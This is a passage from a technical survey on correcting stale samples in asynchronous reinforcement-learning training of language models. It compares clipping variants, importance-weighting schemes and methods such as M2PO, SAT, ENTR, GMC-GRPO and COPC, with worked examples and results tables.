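Clipping checks only the token that the sampler wrote at each position, so it does not limit the total variation distance between the current policy and the sampling policy. That distance could not exceed 0.1 if every token in the vocabulary had a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Even the sampled token's ratio can move further past the bound, because clipping removes only that token's own gradient, and the gradients of other tokens change the same weights.

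The ratio is also a poor measure of how much probability has moved. A token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.03 has a ratio of 3, far outside the clipping bounds, but contributes only 0.01 to the total variation. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 contributes 0.045, yet its ratio of 1.1 is within the bounds.

Even a strict limit on every token would guarantee little for long responses. Yang and colleagues give a lower bound on the change in average reward $J$ from the sampler $\mu$ to the learner $\pi$,

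$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L - 4\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s_t)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the gain that a simple linear estimate predicts, $\xi$ is the largest possible size of the reward, and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$. With $\xi = 1$ and a distance of 0.1 at each of 4,000 positions, the penalty is 1,600, while average reward can rise by 2 at most. Clipping may work well in practice, but this theory does not explain why.

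### Very stale data, with and without clipping

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, tested how much of the harm from old samples comes from clipping. They stored each batch of responses and trained on it 256 updates later, using every response once. For the first 256 updates, the data came from the original model.

With the usual clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, GRPO learned more slowly from stale data than from fresh data and reached lower accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues removed the clip, the model at first did much better than the clipped one and sometimes matched training on fresh data, but it then collapsed. Clipping evidently discarded some of the useful information in the stale samples.

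Among 90 million tokens from a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the further a token's ratio was from 1, the higher the average entropy at its position. The words most often clipped included "First", "simplify", "Thus" and "verify", which begin or connect steps of reasoning. These words made up a small share of the text. In a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, clipping affected 1.22% of tokens on stale data and 0.05% on fresh data. But a word that decides which method the model tries next can affect everything after it.

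Zheng and colleagues explain the early success and later collapse as a trade-off between bias and variance. Clipping biases the gradient by removing some tokens' contributions, but without it, a few very large ratios eventually make the gradient too noisy. The unclipped gradient still has some bias, although they call it strictly unbiased. The objective weights each token by its own ratio but ignores how the probability of the preceding tokens has changed, and Yang and colleagues derive the resulting error term.

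Their method, M2PO, replaces the fixed bounds with a limit on the average squared log ratio,

$$M_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log r_i)^2.$$

M2PO considers only tokens that ordinary clipping could affect, those with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1 or a negative advantage and a ratio below 1. If the average squared log ratio of these tokens, $M_2$, exceeds 0.04, M2PO removes the token with the largest squared log ratio and recalculates $M_2$, repeating until it no longer exceeds 0.04.

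Suppose a batch has 1,000 such tokens, of which 990 have a log ratio of 0.1 and ten have a ratio of 3. The squared log of 3 is about 1.21, so $M_2$ is about 0.022, which is below the limit, and M2PO keeps every token. Ordinary clipping would remove the ten. If 40 tokens had a ratio of 3, $M_2$ would be about 0.058, which is above the limit, and M2PO would remove 16 of them.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight maths benchmarks.

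| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

On the largest model, M2PO removed 0.06% of tokens, about a twentieth of what GRPO clipped on the same stale data. AReaL's decoupled objective had worked well with a staleness limit of eight steps, but it broke down early at this much greater lag.

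The comparison with fresh data somewhat overstates how well M2PO handles stale data. M2PO trained on stale data scored higher than GRPO trained on fresh data for five of the six models. Old data is unlikely to be better than new data, so M2PO probably improves training for reasons unrelated to lag. The proper reference would be M2PO trained on fresh data, but the results table does not include it. Zheng and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks.

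*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also supports the central finding. It reports strong early learning on highly stale samples after widening the bounds to 0 and 5. Training later became unstable, which the paper traces to tokens with low ratios and negative advantages. The ordinary lower bound removes the gradients of these tokens, so it may be worth keeping even where the upper bound does harm. M2PO is no longer the best reported method for highly stale samples. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) presents a method that scored 1.4 points higher on average with an 8-billion-parameter model.

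### Tighter bounds for the stalest tokens

M2PO clips fewer tokens than GRPO. Yang and colleagues went the other way in July 2026 with the Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region (SAT), which clips more. For each batch, SAT finds the 90th percentile $q$ of the absolute log ratios. A token at or below $q$ keeps the ordinary bounds. For a token with a larger log ratio $d$, SAT multiplies the distance between 1 and the bound by

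$$c = \frac{1}{1 + (d/q)^2}.$$

It tightens only the upper bound if the ratio is above 1, and only the lower bound if the ratio is below 1. Suppose $q$ is 0.05 and a token has a log ratio of 0.10, or a ratio of 1.105. Then $c$ is 0.2, and the upper bound falls from 1.2 to 1.04. If the advantage is positive, the token loses its gradient, which it would have kept under ordinary clipping. If the advantage is negative, the token keeps its gradient, which would bring the ratio back towards 1.

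Yang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems, sending new weights to the sampler after every training step (lag 1) or every eighth step (lag 8). It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router selects a few of many subnetworks for each token. The sampler's engine and the learner's can select different subnetworks, which adds to the mismatch. Some runs therefore used R3, which makes the learner reuse the sampler's selection. Others used GSPO, which clips one average ratio for the whole response instead of a ratio for each token. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024.

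| Method | Lag 1, fixed bounds | Lag 1, SAT | Lag 8, fixed bounds | Lag 8, SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.25 | 32.71 | 30.17 (later collapsed) | 32.08 |
| GSPO | 32.25 | 34.17 | 31.46 (later collapsed) | 32.71 |
| GRPO with R3 | 31.83 | 33.75 | 29.58 | 33.13 |
| GSPO with R3 | 34.00 | 35.83 | 33.13 | 34.79 |

SAT scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.6 points. The largest improvement over plain GRPO, 4.6 points, includes the effects of GSPO and R3. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single run on 30 problems, so the consistency of the gains is better evidence than the size of any one of them. No SAT run collapsed, but neither did the fixed-bound runs with R3, so tighter bounds are not the only way to keep training stable at this lag.

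The same experiments included DPPO, a method by Qi and colleagues that limits the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the probability ratio. It scored 33.96 at lag 1 and 32.71 at lag 8, about the same as SAT with GSPO and without R3. This implementation applied DPPO's limit in addition to the ordinary clip, so it could not allow rare tokens larger ratio changes than the clip already allowed.

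Because $q$ is relative to the batch, SAT doesn't treat a large log ratio specially if many others are just as large. If $q$ lay outside the ordinary bounds, SAT would change nothing, because every token above $q$ would already be outside them. Yang and colleagues note that the policy can still move beyond the bounds even with SAT.

Both clipping less and clipping more can help. The experiments differ in lag (256 updates against at most eight steps) and in the source of the large ratios, which come partly from mismatch when the model is a mixture of experts. A large ratio may reflect something the learner has recently learned or only a numerical difference between engines, and its size alone doesn't show which.

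### Bounds that depend on entropy

Zhao and colleagues use entropy to try to distinguish them. In their rollouts, log ratios were generally larger at positions with higher entropy, where many continuations are plausible and a modest change in the weights shifts probability among them. They found a different pattern at positions with very low entropy, where a tiny mismatch can produce a large ratio if the model is almost certain of the next token but the sampler picks another. If that token has a probability of 0.001 in one engine and 0.002 in the other, the ratio is 2 or 0.5 even though the weights are identical.

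Their Entropy-Normalized Trust Region (ENTR) keeps a token only if

$$\frac{(\log r)^2}{H} \le \tau,$$

where $H$ is the sampler's entropy at that position and $\tau$ is 1.0 or 1.6 depending on the task. (A tiny constant added to $H$ prevents division by zero.) With $\tau = 1$ and an entropy of 1.5, ENTR accepts ratios from 0.29 to 3.4. If the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 and the accepted range shrinks to 0.79–1.27. A token that has gone from 0.01 to 0.03 would therefore pass at the first position but not at the second.

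ENTR still applies ordinary clipping to the tokens that pass this test, with bounds of 0.8 and 1.28 in these experiments, so a token with a ratio of 3 and a positive advantage gets no gradient at either position. Zhao and colleagues present ENTR as a way to preserve exploration, and it does keep high-entropy tokens that some other masks remove. But compared with ordinary asynchronous GRPO, it can only remove gradients, so any improvement has to come from what it filters out.

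The improvement is substantial. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over seven question-answering datasets for Search-R1 and over three years of AIME problems for maths.

| Task | Synchronous GRPO | Asynchronous GRPO | M2PO | ENTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with search (Search-R1) | 36.20 | 30.87 | 34.08 | 35.74 |
| Long searches (BrowseComp-Plus) | 38.55 | 28.91 | 33.72 | 37.34 |
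| Maths with tools (GSM8K) | 96.07 | 60.72 | 95.28 | 95.69 |
| Maths in a single response (AIME) | 17.54 | 13.61 | 16.29 | 17.04 |

In the AIME runs, a training step took 515 seconds with ENTR, 491 with asynchronous GRPO and 1,356 with synchronous GRPO.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether it matters which tokens a method removes. On GSM8K, they set four methods to remove 0.07% of tokens at the start, then kept the thresholds fixed. ENTR ended up removing 0.12% of tokens, with an accuracy of 95.7%, and M2PO 0.24%, with 94.4%. IcePop and KPop, which keep a token only if its probability has not changed too much, ended up removing 19% and 17%, with accuracies of 65.3% and 70.5%. The heavy masking may have caused the low accuracies, or it may have resulted from instability, because ratios grow once a run becomes unstable and any fixed threshold then removes more tokens. Comparing ENTR with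 M2PO is more informative because both runs stayed stable. The tokens M2PO removed had an average entropy of 1.89, against 0.11 for ENTR, but the accuracies differed by only 1.3 points.

ENTR reduces the harm from lag but does not eliminate it. Training remained stable when rollouts waited for up to 30 versions, but reward fell steadily as lag increased. The tests cover maths and tool use but not code generation, and they do not combine ENTR with R3 or a value model. They also leave out SAT, so it is unclear whether ENTR or SAT works better.

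### Can clipping alone improve a model?

Clipping favours tokens that are already likely, so it might change a model's behaviour even if the reward carried no information. Shao and colleagues (2025) argued in *Spurious Rewards* that it can. They trained models with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

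With random rewards, a response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the unclipped updates should roughly cancel out. Clipping disrupts this because it lets a likely token's probability rise by more than an unlikely token's. Shao and colleagues concluded that clipping can strengthen habits from pretraining, some of which happen to help with maths. The training reward would not reflect this improvement, because if each response has an even chance of earning 1 or 0, the average stays near 0.5 however good the answers become.

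Later work disputes this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains largely to contamination, meaning that MATH-500 problems were in the Qwen models' pretraining data and the models were recalling them. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and others instead attributed the gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards sometimes made models worse.

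Chen and colleagues accept that random rewards can help but reject clipping as the cause. They derived a limit on how much the upper bound can change the objective and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. They found that clipping lowers entropy, but lower entropy did not reliably improve accuracy. They also report gains for Llama models, which makes it less likely that contamination explains all the gains. However, this result conflicts with Shao and colleagues, who often found no gain for Llama3. The cause of the gains remains unsettled.

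This dispute is about clipping, not lag, and it does not show that stale samples can improve a model by themselves. Lag does make any bias from clipping more relevant, because more tokens reach the bounds.

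## Correcting stale samples with importance weights

Importance weighting changes how much each sample counts, whereas clipping can only turn off a token's gradient. The weights are chosen so that a weighted average over the sampler's responses equals the average over the learner's own. For long responses, the exact weights vary too much to be useful, so practical methods accept some bias to get smaller or more even weights.

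### Recovering the learner's gradient

The learner needs the policy gradient averaged over responses from its own policy $\pi$, but the queue holds responses from the sampler $\mu$. Write the average as a sum over all possible responses, then multiply and divide each term by $\mu(y)$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

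The ratio $w = \pi(y)/\mu(y)$ is the response's importance weight.

Suppose a model has only two possible responses, one correct and one wrong, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the correct one. The sampler produced the correct response with probability 0.5, and the learner now produces it with probability 0.8. The sampler's groups are half correct on average, so the advantages are +1 for the correct response and −1 for the wrong one. The learner's $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.2 for the correct response and −0.8 for the wrong one, and the importance weights are 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

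| Average over | From the correct response | From the wrong response | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's responses | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Sampler's responses, unweighted | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Sampler's responses, weighted | 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.32 |

Without weights, the expected gradient is more than 50% too large, because the batch contains more mistakes than the learner would now make. The weights average 1 over the sampler's responses (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4), as exact importance weights always do.

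Weighting the responses does not correct advantages computed from an older policy's responses. The example holds the advantages fixed. If the learner had generated the groups itself, 80% of the responses would have been correct, GRPO would have set the advantages at about +0.5 and −2, and the expected gradient would have been 0.40.

If the loss multiplies $w$ by $\log\pi$, the code has to treat $w$ as a constant. Li shows that differentiating through the weight adds a spurious term. Since $\nabla w = w\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient becomes $wA\,(1+\log\pi)\,\nabla\log\pi$. The factor $1+\log\pi$ is negative for any probability below 0.37, which includes almost every complete response, so training would make good responses less likely. PPO's clipped objective avoids this problem because it contains the ratio instead of the ratio's product with $\log\pi$. If the ratio's denominator is the sampler's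 probability $\mu$, the objective already weights each token by $\pi/\mu$, and a second weight would apply the correction twice.

### Long responses and missing ones

A response's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so weights vary more for longer responses. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) tracked these products for rewarded responses during GRPO training and found that very large ones destabilize training.

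Weighting also cannot recover a response that the sampler never wrote. Suppose the learner uses a new proof method in 10% of its responses and the sampler used it in one of every 10,000. About 19 in 20 batches of 512 responses contain no example of the method and so provide no information about it, while the remaining one usually contains a single example with a weight of 1,000. The average update over many batches is correct, but no individual update is close to it. If the sampler's probability of using the method were exactly zero, the average would be wrong too.

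### Token-level and response-level weights

For the gradient of token $t$, the response's weight splits into three factors:

$$w = \underbrace{\prod_{k<t} r_k}_{\text{reaching this point}} \times \underbrace{r_t}_{\text{choosing this token}} \times \underbrace{\prod_{k>t} r_k}_{\text{continuing from here}}.$$

Token-level weighting keeps only $r_t$. Its variance is low, but it doesn't account for how likely the learner is to generate the text before or after that token. Li gives a bias of order $T^2\Delta_{\max}$, where $T$ is the response length and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference between the policies at any token. Doubling the length can therefore quadruple the bias.

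Response-level weighting uses all three factors. It is unbiased unless a cap or mask is applied, but it has high variance. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes an intermediate choice, the cumulative token ratio, which multiplies only the ratios up to token $t$. The paper presents it as unbiased, with less variance than the full product. Leaving out the later ratios adds no bias if the advantage already reflects how the learner would continue.

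Truncated importance sampling (TIS) replaces $w$ with $\min(w, c)$. This limits the variance but gives too little weight to responses that have become more likely under the learner. With a cap of 1.2 in the two-response example, the correct response's weight falls from 1.6 to 1.2 and the expected gradient from 0.32 to 0.28. Li gives typical caps of 1.5 to 5 for tokens and 2 to 10 for whole responses.

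Masking sets any weight outside chosen bounds to zero. An upper bound of 1.2 would remove the correct response and leave a gradient of 0.16, so masking has the larger bias here. Li still recommends it for severe mismatch, when the samples with the largest weights are likely to be garbage.

GSPO instead uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios,

$$s = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^{1/T} = w^{1/T}.$$

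It clips $s$ as PPO clips a token's ratio, so a clipped response loses its entire gradient. According to *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), the $T$-th root reduces variance and allows one clipping range for responses of all lengths. While $s$ is within the bounds, *HISPO* (2026) gives the response's gradient as

$$s\,A\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so every token gets the same weight.

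The root also removes most of the importance correction. A response of 4,000 tokens with a true weight of 2.7 has $s = 2.7^{1/4000} \approx 1.00025$, so GSPO weights it almost as if it were fresh. In practice, GSPO therefore mainly filters which responses the learner trains on.

### The choices applied to one batch

Consider one group of four responses with these ratios.

| Response | Reward | Token ratios | Product | Geometric mean |
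|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 2.70 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 for each of 100 tokens | 2.70 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The next table shows what each method does with them. GSPO's bounds are much wider than in real training because three of the responses have only four tokens.

| Method | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
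|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token truncation, cap 2 | Unchanged | First ratio falls to 2 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Token masking, 0.5 to 2 | Unchanged | Loses first token | Unchanged | Loses first token |
| Response truncation, cap 2 | Weight 0.99 | Weight 2 | Weight 2 | Weight 0.36 |
| Response masking, 0.5 to 2 | Weight 0.99 | No gradient | No gradient | No gradient |
| GSPO, 0.9 to 1.1 | Weight 1.00 | No gradient | Weight 1.01 | No gradient |

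Responses 2 and 3 have the same product, but the learner has tripled the probability of one token in response 2 and changed no token's probability in response 3 by more than 1%. Response masking removes both. Li calls this the length trap, because a model trained with response masking learns mostly from short responses even when the policies differ equally at every token.

A geometric mean avoids the bias against long responses if the ratios drift steadily in one direction, but random noise can create a bias against short ones. Li gives 0.999 to 1.001 as typical bounds for a mask based on the geometric mean. With independent noise of 2% per token, as in the earlier ESS example, these bounds would remove about 62% of 100-token responses but fewer than 1% of 4,000-token responses, because noise averages out over a long response.

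### V-trace, the origin of truncation in distributed training

The same staleness arose in IMPALA, which trained game-playing agents. *IMPACT* (2019) describes how the workers' policies diverge from the learner's as the number of workers grows. IMPALA's correction, V-trace, adjusts the targets for a value model, which predicts future reward. Munos and colleagues had already truncated importance ratios in Retrace in 2016, and V-trace applied the idea in large distributed systems.

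With $V(s_i)$ for the predicted value at step $i$, $R_i$ for the reward there and $\gamma$ for a discount on later rewards, the prediction error is $\delta_i = R_i + \gamma V(s_{i+1}) - V(s_i)$. The target is

$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\Big(\prod_{j=t}^{i-1}c_j\Big)\rho_i\,\delta_i, \qquad \rho_i = \min(\bar\rho,\, r_i), \quad c_j = \min(\bar c,\, r_j).$$

*IMPALA* (2018) shows that the cap $\bar\rho$ determines which policy's value the targets converge to, while the cap $\bar c$ affects how fast they converge. Raising $\bar\rho$ increases the variance, but $\bar c$ matters most for variance because the formula multiplies many $c_j$ together.

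With $\bar\rho = 1$ in the two-response example, truncation assigns min(0.5, 0.8) = 0.5 to the correct response and min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2 to the wrong one. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 71% and 29%. The value model would learn the value of a policy between the sampler (50% correct) and the learner (80%).

The product of $c_j$ is a problem for long texts. With $\bar c = 1$, a ratio above 1 cannot compensate for one below 1, so the product can only shrink. Noise of 2% in each token's ratio would reduce the product to about 0.02 after 500 tokens, so a reward at the end of a long response would hardly affect the targets for its beginning.

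### Decoupled PPO

Ordinary PPO uses the sampler's policy both to correct for old samples and as the anchor for clipping. Decoupled PPO, from *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021), separates these roles. It adds a proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, which is a recent version of the learner, and optimizes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}A,\; \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\Big)A\Big)$$

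for each token. Clipping limits how far the learner moves from its own recent policy, and the factor in front corrects for the sampler.

The earlier token's probability rose from 0.50 under the sampler to 0.61, which is past standard PPO's upper bound. If the recent policy also gives it 0.61, the clipped ratio in decoupled PPO is 1, and the token gets a gradient with a weight of 1.22. Its probability can rise to 0.73 before clipping removes the gradient. The correction factor $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$ is essential because, without it, a pipeline that uses a recent policy as the anchor treats stale samples as if that policy had generated them. Li identifies this error as a key cause of unstable training.

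Decoupled PPO coped better with stale samples than standard PPO in the AReaL experiments, but it needs an extra pass through the model to compute $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, measured this cost at about 4 to 8 seconds per training step. Their approximation takes about a thousandth of a second because it interpolates between two probabilities that the pipeline already has:

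$$\log\pi_{\text{prox}} = \alpha\log\mu + (1-\alpha)\log\pi, \qquad \alpha = 1/d,$$

where $d$ is the lag in training steps. (For fresh samples, $\alpha$ is 1.)

| Training run | Method | Final evaluation reward | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B parameters, GSM8K | Synchronous GRPO | 0.793 | 2.36 |
| | Decoupled, exact | 0.797 | 1.82 |
| | A-3PO | 0.791 | 1.53 |
| 8B parameters, harder maths | Synchronous GRPO | 0.443 | 26.15 |
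| | Decoupled, exact | 0.627 | 16.10 |
| | A-3PO | 0.623 | 14.54 |

The paper's headline speed-up of 1.8 times is relative to synchronous training. A-3PO took 16% less time than exact decoupled PPO on the small model and 10% less on the larger one. The low synchronous score at 8 billion parameters probably comes from the settings of that run rather than from a benefit of stale data.

A-3PO's clipping weakens as lag grows. At a lag of $d$ steps, it clips the ratio $(\pi/\mu)^{1/d}$, so with the usual upper bound of 1.2, a token loses its gradient only if its full ratio $\pi/\mu$ exceeds $1.2^d$. This threshold is 4.3 at a lag of eight steps and about 117,000 at 64. A-3PO does not cap the remaining factor, $(\pi/\mu)^{1-1/d}$.

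In *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, He, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested A-3PO at average lags of about 140 to 160 updates. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, A-3PO had the best sampled accuracy of all methods. With an 8-billion-parameter model, its reward rose quickly and then collapsed to nearly zero around update 430. They attribute the collapse to the uncapped weights.

### When the old probabilities are missing

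Decoupled PPO's correction factor mixes engine mismatch with lag when the pipeline lacks the value that separates them, the training engine's probability under the sampler's weights. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) calls this the missing-old-logit problem. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities.)

In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.56, the engines differ by only 2%. Without the 0.49, a mask for engine mismatch might test the full ratio of 1.12 and remove the token. In that case, changing the threshold for either masking or clipping also changes the effect of the other.

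The paper examines three exact corrections, all of which add work or delay. A pipeline can keep snapshots of old weights and track which version produced each sample, run a dedicated model to compute the old probabilities, or interrupt unfinished rollouts to synchronize the versions.

The repair with less overhead uses PPO-EWMA, which also comes from the 2021 paper on decoupled PPO. Its proximal policy is an exponentially weighted moving average of recent policies. The revised version adjusts the averaging speed to the lag. It also resets the average when too few tokens pass the mismatch mask, because the average can otherwise drift so far from the samples that the mask stops working. In tests on dense and mixture-of-experts models, *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* found exact recovery to be a useful upper bound, while PPO-EWMA improved training speed and final performance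 with much less system overhead. PPO-EWMA may be unreliable if the lag is erratic or extreme.

### GMC-GRPO: capping a group's average weight

Two methods published in October 2026 take different approaches to the remaining error. Group mass capping (GMC-GRPO), by He and colleagues, is based on a convergence bound that contains the gradient's average squared size and its squared bias. Capping the weights controls the size, so lag affects the bound only through the bias that the cap introduces. The method is designed to minimize this bias by limiting each group's average weight instead of each response's weight.

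If the $G$ responses to a prompt have an average weight of $\bar w$, GMC-GRPO multiplies every weight in the group by

$$\min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{1+\epsilon}{\bar w}\Big).$$

The experiments use $\epsilon = 0.28$. In the batch of four, the average weight is 1.69, so the factor is 1.28 / 1.69 = 0.76, and the weights become 0.75, 2.05, 2.05 and 0.27. TIC-GRPO, which masks each response whose weight exceeds the same threshold, would remove responses 2 and 3.

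Exact weights average 1 over the sampler's responses, so in a large group $\bar w$ is usually close to 1 and GMC-GRPO rarely rescales the weights. For fixed policies, its bias disappears as the group grows, whereas masking single responses remains biased at any group size. GMC-GRPO limits the size of a noisy update, but it scales every weight by the same factor, so one response can still dominate. In the earlier example with seven weights of 1 and one of 8, the largest weight still makes up 53% of the total after rescaling.

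He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths for 800 updates at fixed lags. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem. Its accuracy before training was 25.6%.

| Lag in updates | GRPO | TIC-GRPO | GMC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| 32 | 45.2 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
| 64 | 40.9 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| 128 | 35.3 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
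| 256 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 48.3 |
| 512 | 30.2 | 38.2 | 42.0 |

Most of the gain over GRPO comes from using response-level weights, and group capping adds a clear benefit only at lags of 128 or more. The results at the longest lag are hard to interpret because the original model generated the data for the first 512 of the 800 updates.

In a second set of runs, longer responses waited longer, as in a real pipeline, with average lags of about 140 to 160. The scores are average sampled accuracies on six maths benchmarks. VCPO, the variance-controlled method of Huang and colleagues, truncates response weights and adjusts the learning rate based on the ESS.

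| Model | GRPO | VCPO | TIC-GRPO | GMC-GRPO | A-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 21.6 | 38.8 | 37.8 | 41.5 | 45.3 |
| 4B | 28.0 | 33.6 | 51.8 | 56.2 | 54.7 |
| 8B | 36.1 | 43.6 | 58.0 | 59.6 | Collapsed |

These figures do not show that masking is better than truncation, because VCPO also lowers its learning rate when the ESS is low and may have learned less in the same number of updates. When the models always choose the most likely token, GMC-GRPO's lead over masking shrinks to 0.1 points at 8 billion parameters and becomes a 0.8-point deficit at 4 billion.

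Larger groups helped GMC-GRPO early in training, as the theory predicts. At a lag of 128, after 200 updates, it trailed TIC-GRPO by 1.1 points with four responses per group, but led by 3.8 with eight and 7.1 with 32. After 800 updates, it led by 2.3, 3.6 and 1.4 points, respectively, so group size mainly affected learning speed.

### COPC: correcting the advantages too

*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the third factor of the response weight, how the learner would continue. Suppose that a token begins an algebraic substitution that the sampler completed correctly one time in five and the learner now completes correctly four times in five. An advantage computed from the sampler's continuations would make the token look like a poor choice, and the token's importance ratio would change only how strongly training discourages it. The paper calls this problem advantage staleness.

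COPC (coupled off-policy correction) trains a value model and weights each later prediction error by a clipped importance ratio. Without discounting, as in the experiments, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \sum_{j>t}\bar r_j\,\delta_j, \qquad \bar r_j = \mathrm{clip}(r_j,\; 1-\epsilon_\ell,\; 1+\epsilon_h).$$

Unlike V-trace, COPC doesn't multiply ratios along the response, so a late reward can still influence early tokens. The value model trains on similarly corrected targets. With exact ratios, these targets converge to the learner's values, and clipping the ratios shifts them towards the sampler's. The convergence proof assumes that both policies are fixed, but both change during training.

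COPC masks tokens in the policy update when their ratio lies outside set bounds, as SAO does. The main experiments use bounds of 0.8 and 1.28 for both masking and clipping. Masked tokens still contribute to the value targets and to the advantages of earlier tokens.

The two corrections interact. If $\Delta$ is the error in a token's weight and $e$ is the error in its advantage, the error in their product is

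$$(r+\Delta)(A+e) - rA = \Delta A + r e + \Delta e.$$

Because of the last term, the best setting for one correction can depend on the setting of the other. Hu and colleagues varied both intervals at lags of 8, 12 and 16 and measured accuracy on AIME 2025. At all three lags, widening the advantage interval improved accuracy when the masking interval was narrow but reduced it when the masking interval was wide.

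They describe this as strong correction on one side favouring weak correction on the other, but they count a narrow interval as strong correction. For the advantages, a narrower interval means less correction, and an interval of zero width removes the correction by setting every ratio to 1. So they found that tight masking works best when the advantages are corrected more for staleness.

The table gives average accuracy in percent. The maths runs used a 4-billion-parameter model with a maximum lag of 8, and the search runs used a 3-billion-parameter model with a maximum lag of 14.

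| Method | Maths with tools | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.63 | 37.40 |
| V-trace | 45.35 | 37.80 |
| SAO | 47.85 | 39.77 |
| AReaL (decoupled PPO) | 48.26 | 41.80 |
| COPC without advantage correction | 48.11 | 40.80 |
| COPC | 50.29 | 44.57 |

Removing only the advantage correction lowers performance by 2.2 points in maths and 3.8 in search, which is good evidence that this correction is responsible for the gain. In search, the run without it also deteriorated sharply late in training, as did most of the rival asynchronous methods, while full COPC stayed stable. A maths training step took 239 seconds with COPC, 237 with asynchronous PPO and 411 with synchronous PPO.

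Hu and colleagues also trained COPC on maths at lags from 8 to 64. Training remained stable, and final accuracy on AIME 2025 was similar at every lag. COPC therefore tolerates a lag of 64, but they did not test the other methods in these runs, so we can't tell whether it still outperforms them at that lag.

### Storage, losses and tests compared

All of these methods need the sampler's probability for every token, recorded when the token is generated. The table lists what else each method needs, what it discards, and its main tests.

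| Method | Also needs | Discards | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response truncation (VCPO) | Nothing | Weight above the cap | Maths, up to 8B, lag about 140–160 |
| Token masking (SAO) | Value model | Tokens outside the bounds | Maths and software, 30B |
| Response masking (TIC-GRPO) | Nothing | Responses above the bound | Maths, up to 8B, lag up to 512 |
| GSPO | Nothing | Responses outside the clip | Maths, 30B, lag of 1 and 8 steps |
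| V-trace | Value model | Weight above the caps | Games; maths and search, lag up to 14 |
| Decoupled PPO | Recent policy's probabilities | Tokens outside the clip | Maths and code; failed at a lag of 256 |
| A-3PO | Version of each token | Few tokens at high lag | Maths, up to 8B; collapsed at 8B with a lag of about 140 |
| PPO-EWMA | Moving average of the weights | Tokens outside the mask or clip | Agent tasks, dense and mixture-of-experts models |
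| GMC-GRPO | Complete groups | Average group weight above the cap | Maths, up to 8B, lag up to 512 |
| COPC | Value model | Policy gradient of tokens outside the bounds | Maths, 4B, lag up to 64; search, 3B, lag up to 14 |

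## Plateaus and jumps in reward that stale samples can cause

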